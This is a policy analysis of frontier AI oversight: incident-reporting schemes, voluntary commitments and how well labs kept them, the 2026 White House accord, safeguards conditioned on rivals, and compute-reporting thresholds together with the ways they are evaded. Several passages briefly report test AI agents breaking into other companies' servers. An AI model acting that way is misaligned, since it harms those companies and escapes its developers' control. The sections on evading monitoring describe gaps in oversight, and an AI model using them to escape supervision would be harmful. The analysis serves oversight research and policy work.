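Suppose the three missing labs ran 75% of the world's tests of the most capable agents. The alliance could then cover at most 25% of those tests, however many banks and software companies signed up. If the three labs joined, membership would rise by about 2.5% and its maximum coverage would quadruple.

Coverage of failures outside the labs could be much better. A bank that uses Claude could report an incident involving it even though Anthropic isn't a member, and so could Amazon or Microsoft if the incident happened on their cloud services. But the break-ins that prompted the proposal started in the developers' own tests, which customers and cloud providers would usually see little of.

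The three labs may have reasons other than free-riding for staying out. The alliance campaigns for regulators to support open models. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was concerned that people would turn open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, into weapons, and he called for compulsory safety testing of all models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of open-weight models that same week, so Amodei's objection probably doesn't explain why those two labs are staying out.

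Combining an incident exchange with a political campaign is a mistake if the campaign keeps out the labs with the most to report. A safe harbour would not change Amodei's mind about open models. Separating the exchange from the campaign might help. The draft seems to allow this, since SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems and its proposed members include model developers in general.

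On 2 September Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance over to the Linux Foundation, which may reassure companies that compete with Nvidia or depend on its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by then. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September. No final version or starting date seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so SAFE remains a proposal.

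### Who would get the lessons

Accascina supports SAFE but worries that its lessons will stay among its members. The draft allows SAFE to publish findings when it is safe to do so, and he asks whose safety that means. A company could easily present damage to its reputation as a danger to the public. He wants reports to be confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, temporary exceptions that somebody else can review. The company involved could correct errors and identify specific risks, but it would not make the final decision.

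Accascina also objects that SAFE gives no public institution a controlling role. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports it receives, whereas SAFE would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". He compares this with the management of internet names, which the US government began handing to a private body in 1998. By his account, that arrangement took nearly 20 years to gain international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories of incident and distribute the lessons, but he does not ask for a veto or access to confidential reports. He wants their role settled before the pilot, because habits formed then will be hard to change.

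The alliance does not seem to have replied to him publicly. The shared catalogue of tests, detection rules and guidance proposed in the Linux Foundation's announcement would address part of the first complaint, but little of the second. When Flores asked what SAFE could offer without any independent way to detect incidents, Accascina himself replied that it would at least be "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

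Publishing every lesson would make SAFE more useful, but it would also let OpenAI, Google and Anthropic learn from other companies' reports without filing any. Sharing lessons only with members would give those companies a reason to join, but nobody outside SAFE would benefit. SAFE could compromise by warning members at once and publishing the lesson a few weeks later. But urgent warnings would have to go to everyone immediately, and early access to those warnings would be a company's strongest reason to join.

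### Singapore's cross-border pilot

A government proposal would collect incident reports from the users of AI as well. At a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of serious failures and near misses. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his reasoning that lessons should not stay within one country or company.

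EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes how the pilot might work. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one. They would then look for secure ways to exchange reports, test the process and decide whether a wider scheme was practical. Governments, businesses and other users could report events that fall below existing legal thresholds. A few interested countries could begin without waiting for the rest.

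Starting small makes sense because each participant's reports add to what the others can learn. Three countries would benefit even if no others joined, though they could not estimate how often AI systems fail worldwide. Users should be more willing to report than developers, because a hospital or ministry whose AI system fails is often the victim. It may still keep quiet if its own staff set the system up badly.

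User reports from several countries could also make a safe harbour more attractive to developers, because failures would be more likely to become public even if developers did not disclose them. These reports would not help much with failures during a lab's internal tests, which customers never see.

Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said experts from interested countries would continue to discuss AI safety and security. They set no timetable and did not say in their joint statement that anyone had accepted the pilot.

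## Voluntary commitments by frontier developers: who signed and who delivered

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stayed out of the alliance behind SAFE, but since 2023 they have signed four major sets of voluntary commitments to governments. A company that signs one mostly promises to manage the safety of its own models, which is less risky than telling rivals about its failures. Other large developers have been more selective about which commitments they sign.

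| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anthropic, Google, OpenAI** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Amazon, Microsoft** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| **Meta** | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | Signed | Signed one chapter | Signed |

A signature shows membership but says little about contribution.

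### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No Chinese developer took part.

The companies promised to have internal and outside testers check their models for dangerous capabilities, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders who found flaws. They said they would develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

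The commitments had no deadlines or penalties. They were to last until regulation covered the same ground.

The commitments also covered fewer models than they seemed to. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have released a new model as powerful as GPT-4 without being bound by the text. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

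In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports as evidence.

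The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the commitment about model weights, averaging 17% (8 of 48 possible points), and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. This is the reverse of adverse selection. But Forum members also had the most to publish and the most staff to write it up, so the pattern doesn't show that joining the Forum improves a company's conduct.

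Public evidence can miss private compliance, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company that does 24 of the 30 scored actions but documents only 15 gets the same 50% as a company that does just those 15 and documents them all. The problem is worst for model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences might help a thief. The 17% score for protecting weights is therefore weak evidence that companies left them unprotected, but good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they had. Some signatories also hardly developed models of their own, so the promise to protect weights had little to do with their business.

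The scores could also be too generous. A company could earn a point for a practice it described but no outsider had checked, or for something it was already doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, setting out what they did about each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken anyway. Such reports would take little effort and would make it harder for a company to sign and do nothing.

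### Seoul: twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

The next round included companies from more countries. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, among them Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, the US start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, are in neither group.

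Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would define in the framework what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

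Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These were ten of the original 16 and two of the four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

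Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so those can't be credited to the commitments. Most of the other frameworks appeared shortly before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025. This timing suggests that a public deadline gets companies to publish, at least if they care how they are seen. The companies that published nothing seem to have suffered no consequences.

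Some of the frameworks also fell short of what the developers had promised. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six had both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42). Three, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, did not define the capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

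METR recorded whether each element was present. Other researchers graded the quality of the twelve frameworks in an assessment released in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, what it does about them, and who inside the company is responsible.

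Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice on each point would have scored 54%, so even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying its peers.

These grades are harsh partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They also measure documents rather than conduct, and a company with careful engineers might have a vague framework. But vagueness is a serious fault in a promise to rivals, because if nobody can tell when a company has broken its word, rivals cannot hold it to account or safely make their own promises depend on it.

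Publishing a framework is no longer voluntary for the largest developers, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to write one, publish it and comply with it.

### The EU code of practice

In the EU, the voluntary commitments set out how developers can meet duties that were already law. The European Commission published a code of practice three weeks before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of the most capable models.

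Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, while those that don't sign have to show it by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Act delayed the Commission's power to fine these developers until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

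More than two dozen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer did. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright.

A company that refuses to sign a purely voluntary pledge avoids the whole burden of keeping it. Meta avoided much less by refusing to sign the code, since the Act still applies to its models in Europe. Any gain was the difference between the burden of following the code and that of satisfying the Commission in some other way. The xAI case is more encouraging for safety monitoring than it looks, because xAI disliked most of the code but still accepted the chapter on severe risks. If it had been required to accept all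 of the code or none of it, xAI might well have signed nothing.

The code is also more specific than the Seoul commitments. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, and METR quotes a requirement that at least one be a level the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from setting only levels that its existing model has already reached.

However, much of what companies do under the code is hard for outsiders to see. Signatories with the most capable models give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. For example, METR found no published framework from Mistral under the Seoul commitments, but Mistral signed the code and may have told the AI Office a good deal that an evaluation based on public documents would miss.

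### The White House accord of 2026

The fourth round followed the summer's incidents with AI agents. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that September in which about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. That distrust gave the leading developers a shared reason to act.

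On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.) Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, as Stan reports in *‘This is a start’* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

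The accord is less than 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems "in unintended ways".
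2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means it has no legal force. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Gold and Talcott report in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The accord doesn't name any, but it does say that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

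*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had previously promised to. The outside audit is probably the most valuable addition, because the commitments of 2023 and 2024 relied much more on companies' own accounts of what they did.

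As a monitoring scheme, though, the accord has a large gap, because nothing in its four layers obliges a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government or its rivals. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor at Google found a fault that other developers probably shared, Google could fix its own systems without telling them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so some lessons may spread that way.

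The auditor also checks whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what each control is meant to do. Suppose a company's only control on its test agents is a weekly review of their network logs. If staff carry out the review every week, the control is working as intended, even though an agent could break into another company's servers and leave within an afternoon. Without a common minimum standard, weak and strong controls could receive much the same clean audit.

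### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
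| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the board committee that will check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The December statement lists SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI. Rugaber and colleagues explain that xAI is now part of SpaceX. None of the six signatories has left.

The dates make the accord easier to check, but it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies are also supposed to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could begin without knowing what to measure the controls against. That may be an advantage if the auditors help to write the standards, though they would then be partly judging their own work. The board meeting is the least firm commitment, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House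 as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold one by the end of January.

As of 5 December, none of these dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say who has delivered. Hiring an auditor should be the easiest promise to verify, if the companies disclose whom they hired and how much access the auditor has.

There are six signatories, compared with 20 at Seoul, which should make it easier for them to notice if one falls behind. The group includes the three labs with the strongest public models, but a group this small leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Microsoft is willing to sign some pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

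### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. The change would apply only to requirements for those capabilities. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

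A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered the same situation. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made its commitments depend much more on what rivals do. Version 3 separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Its promise to delay a dangerous model now applies mainly when it believes it is well ahead of its competitors.

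There is a good case for these conditional commitments. A developer with a strict safeguard might lose customers every month. If a rival offers an equally capable model without that safeguard, people who want to misuse AI will use the rival's model, so the safeguard will provide very little protection. A developer that could never relax the safeguard in response might refuse to commit, or might commit and then break its promise under pressure. An escape clause can therefore bring in companies that fear acting alone, though it does nothing about companies that are happy to let others be careful.

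The same clauses can spread one company's carelessness to the rest. Suppose five developers each have safeguards worth 10, and one cuts its own to 4. If the others keep theirs at 10, the average is 8.8. If each of them drops to 5, which is still more protective than the first, the average is 4.8. If the first developer then cuts to 3, the others could follow it to 4. The least careful developer therefore determines how far the others can lower their safeguards, even if it has signed nothing itself.

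OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each developer assesses only its own decision. Four developers weakening their safeguards together would plainly make the world more dangerous, but each could honestly conclude that its own cut made little difference. Anthropic's old footnote had the same weakness and lacked OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival.

Which effect matters more depends on the kind of harm. Misuse is close to a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. A developer therefore has some reason to respond to the lowest level of protection among its rivals, as long as the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get. But a rival's poor controls on its test agents are no reason for a company to loosen its own controls against accidents. When OpenAI's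 models broke into Hugging Face, the harm came from OpenAI's own tests, and it would have been just as bad if every other developer had been careless too. OpenAI's clause applies to one area of capability at a time, so the company could use it for some kinds of misuse and leave its controls against accidents unchanged. Anthropic's new policy is harder to defend, because being behind in a race does not make a company's own accidents less likely.

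Another danger is that a developer will wrongly conclude that a rival has dropped its safeguards. Developers can't see much of each other's safeguards, and the published frameworks are often too vague to help. If a developer has five rivals, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly appearing to have dropped its safeguards, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 23%. If the auditors under the White House accord shared their main findings with all six signatories, false alarms would be rarer, and a real breach would be harder to hide.

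There is some evidence that developers will hold back without waiting for their rivals. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. This evidence is limited because it is one decision by one company, made while OpenAI was under heavy legal and political pressure.

Removing the clauses about rivals would not make the frameworks firm, because all twelve that METR examined provide for later changes. A company without such a clause could still rewrite its policy under competitive pressure. A clause that requires a public announcement and sets conditions is probably better than no clause. Rivals can at least learn from OpenAI's clause what would make the company lower its safeguards and how far it would lower them.

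A promise to pause only when ahead is weaker than an unconditional one because it could bind only the leader, even if every developer made it. It would bind nobody if the leading two or three developers were about level.

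## Compute reporting: why one large gap can defeat the scheme

A promise to pause is easier to trust if outsiders can tell whether a company is still training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which is hard to hide from chip suppliers. Compute reporting would give a government some of what those suppliers know. It would cover large training runs and the clusters that can support them. A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one model.

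Developers, cloud providers and chip sellers could all report, but they know different things. A developer knows what it is training and how the model did in safety tests. A cloud provider knows who its customer is, and it knows how many chips the customer has used and for how long because it bills for them. A chip seller knows where it sent its chips but little about what happened afterwards. Officials could check these reports against one another. If a cloud provider reports that a customer used 30,000 chips for three months, and the customer has reported no training run, officials would know to ask the customer about it.

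Most such rules set a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations above which a company must report. This differs from the participation threshold. A government could set the compute threshold so high that only five companies had to report, and the scheme could still fail because one of them did not report.

### The US duty and its end

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used a defence-production law to make reporting compulsory. Developers had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the cluster's location and capacity. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose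 rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers that trained large models.

The department sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed regular reports. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), companies would notify the department every quarter of any such run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop.

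The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, each would need roughly two months of one employee's time. The paperwork was therefore a poor reason for companies to object, though they had other reasons.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. No federal duty to report training runs or clusters seems to have replaced it. Executive Order 14409, signed in 2026, keeps to a voluntary approach but sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration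 also regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. As Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration has not published its framework, and it is unclear which models it covers. The framework may include compute reporting that outsiders don't know about.

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the 10²⁶ figure to decide which developers it covers, but it does not require them to list their runs or clusters. METR notes that the largest developers must send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials may learn more about danger from these summaries than from a count of operations. But cloud providers have no matching duty to report, so the state has little to check the summaries against.

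### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act imposes a binding reporting duty at a threshold ten times lower. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose the systemic risk that the Act presumes above that threshold. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

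The duty falls on developers that put models on the EU market, not on the owners of clusters. A company that trained a model elsewhere and kept it for its own use might never have to notify anyone. Even models that reach the market can spend a long time inside a company first. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

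### How big a gap has to be

A compute register is a weakest-link scheme, and the weak link can be small. By a rough calculation, about 32,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia H100, the standard training chip when Biden signed the order. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

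About 13,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be enough, because each performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second at the same numerical precision. Training at lower precision could roughly halve that number.

| Useful operations per chip per second | Chips for 10²⁵ operations in 90 days | Chips for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ (H100) | 3,200 | 32,000 |
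| 10¹⁵ (Blackwell) | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ (Blackwell, lower precision) | 640 | 6,400 |

A patient developer needs fewer still, since doubling the length of the run halves the number of chips.

Suppose that the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s (a round number for illustration) and that providers holding 95% of them report. The other 5% is a million chips, enough for about 31 hidden runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. Coverage would have to exceed 99.8% to leave too few unreported chips for even one such run.

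How those chips are grouped matters as much as their number. If the missing million were split into 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips, a run on any one of them would take nearly eight years. The size of the largest unreported cluster is therefore a better guide than overall coverage to whether the register works.

By that standard, the US rules as written had a gap. An H100's theoretical maximum is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32,000 of them reach about 3 × 10¹⁹, less than a third of the threshold for reporting a cluster. A cluster just below that threshold could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The developer would still have had to report the run, but a developer that wanted to hide it would not have done so.

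A partial register would still be useful. If 95% of capacity is accounted for, investigators can concentrate on the rest. If the leading developers are training with 10²⁷ operations, a hidden run of 10²⁶ is probably well behind them. That is reassuring for a government worried about losing a race, but less so for one worried about biological weapons, because a model doesn't have to be the world's best to help someone make them.

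A purely voluntary register would work worst, since secretive developers could stay out. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the US government to be insufficient as the drawbacks of transparency grow. They recommend that the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case that happens.

### A few large providers, and ways around them

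The industry's concentration makes near-complete coverage more feasible, because a government can negotiate with and inspect five companies but not 5,000. Egan and colleagues report that the US houses 74.4% of the world's compute and that private companies own almost 94% of the US share. A handful of cloud providers, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, rent out much of the most advanced hardware.

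But if the US figure is right, about a quarter of the world's compute, or some 5 million chips in the example above, is outside the US. The draft US rule would have covered the foreign branches of US companies, which own many overseas data centres, but not foreign companies' clusters outside the US. Chip sellers can't easily fill this gap because chips may end up with someone other than the original buyer. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences.

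In-house computing leaves a domestic gap in reporting because Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, with no separate cloud provider to report on them. Outsiders can still look for the buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, at between 335 and 1,325. Only a minority held AI chips, so a government with satellite images and electricity records would have had a fairly short list to check, though the list must be longer now.

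Finally, a developer can spread one training run over several sites. This used to be very inefficient because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer training methods let distant clusters communicate much less often. The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre as a cluster. The draft rule dropped that condition but required links faster than 300 gigabits a second, so sites joined by slower links would have counted separately.

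### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips.

A provider would add up each customer's compute use and get a warning when the total reached, say, 50% and then 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to establish who owned and controlled the customer and what the chips were for. If the customer refused to say, the provider would cut off access. The provider would also report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, such as those on a sanctions list. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

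The obvious way to evade compute reporting is to split a training run between providers. Bank customers split cash deposits in the same way to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, until Congress made it a crime. A developer that bought a third of 10²⁶ operations from each of three cloud providers would not trigger even the 50% warning at any of them. The providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, and cryptographic methods would let them do so while revealing only the names that two lists share. They would probably want antitrust clearance first, as cybersecurity firms did.

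Banking also shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Cloud providers should face a much lighter burden than banks because so few of their customers would need checking. A national scheme could still lose coverage over time if it drove customers who value privacy to providers abroad, so Egan and Heim want other countries to adopt matching rules. The US has put a narrow version of the idea into its export controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that makes customer checks and remote-access safeguards a condition for case-by-case review of certain chip exports to China.

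### Reporting how much research AI does

A count of operations shows how much computing a company used, but not whether people or AI systems directed the work. Automated AI research has become a concern of its own. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination.

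In October ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group's August blueprint had already set out such a scheme for developers that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each quarter they would tell the government what share of their compute went to autonomous AI work in several kinds of research, and how much of the output a human had reviewed. They would report any major change within four business days.

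These figures would be harder to verify than the size of a run. A cloud provider could confirm that a lab used 50,000 chips, but not that AI agents directed 60% of the work. ARI therefore wants developers to keep records that examiners can inspect, with penalties for knowingly false statements but none for a truthful disclosure alone.

### Trade secrets and the limits of compute

A rival could use a quarterly notice of planned training runs to estimate when a company's next model would come out, and a list of large clusters would help a spy or saboteur. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

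Confidentiality would answer much of this objection. The law behind the draft US rule forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Customer checks require even less disclosure, because the cloud provider already has the billing data and would not have to look at the customer's code. None of these measures protects the data from hackers, which is a good reason to collect only what officials will use.

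The other common objection is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the US draft's reliance on compute thresholds. Some specialised biological models raise weapons concerns despite needing little compute, and better algorithms let developers match an older model's performance with fewer operations.

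Supporters mostly concede that compute is a rough measure of danger. ARI calls it "an imperfect proxy" and wants regulators to review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. The best argument for compute is that a government can know the planned size of a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. The threshold doesn't have to measure danger precisely if it is used only to decide which companies to question.

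Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, however, makes the scheme harder to run. Suppose these improvements halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a developer could train it in 90 days on about 1,600 Blackwell chips instead of 32,000 H100s. Many more organisations can afford a cluster of that size, so the government would have to collect reports from all of them and would find it harder to notice a missing one.

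## Shared testing and threat information among AI developers

Developers exchange information with each other, mostly about flaws in their models, attackers and safety test results. They can choose who receives it, which gives them some control over free-riding. Compute reports, by contrast, go to a government, so a developer learns nothing from the reports its rivals file.

### Exclusion and reciprocity

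Suppose six developers each find one flaw a year that also affects the others' models. Sharing a flaw costs the finder 2 in staff time and legal review and is worth 1 to each developer that hears of it. The table shows what one developer gains in a year if the other five all share.

| | Open database | Members-only group | Members-only group that drops silent firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Joins and shares** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
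| **Joins and shares nothing** | 5 | 5 | 5 in the first year, then 0 |
| **Stays out** | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The members-only group provides a club good, and outsiders miss findings worth 5. But a member that sends no findings still does better than one that sends them, so only reciprocity gives members a reason to contribute. If the others stop sending findings to a firm that sends none, that firm saves 2 once and loses 3 in every later year.

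Six companies can enforce sharing without a formal rule, because each will notice if a rival has sent nothing for a year. This is harder in an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) with hundreds of members and anonymous reports. Even in a small group, though, members can't tell whether a firm that reports no flaws found none or withheld them.

Exclusion harms outsiders, since a seventh developer whose model had all six flaws would not hear about any of them. It could also harm the members' own customers, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can switch to the unfixed model.

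Security, as well as free-riding, is a reason to keep such information within a group. A public description of a working attack on a model's safeguards would help attackers until every developer had fixed the flaw, so even unselfish developers would keep some findings private for a while.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

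- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

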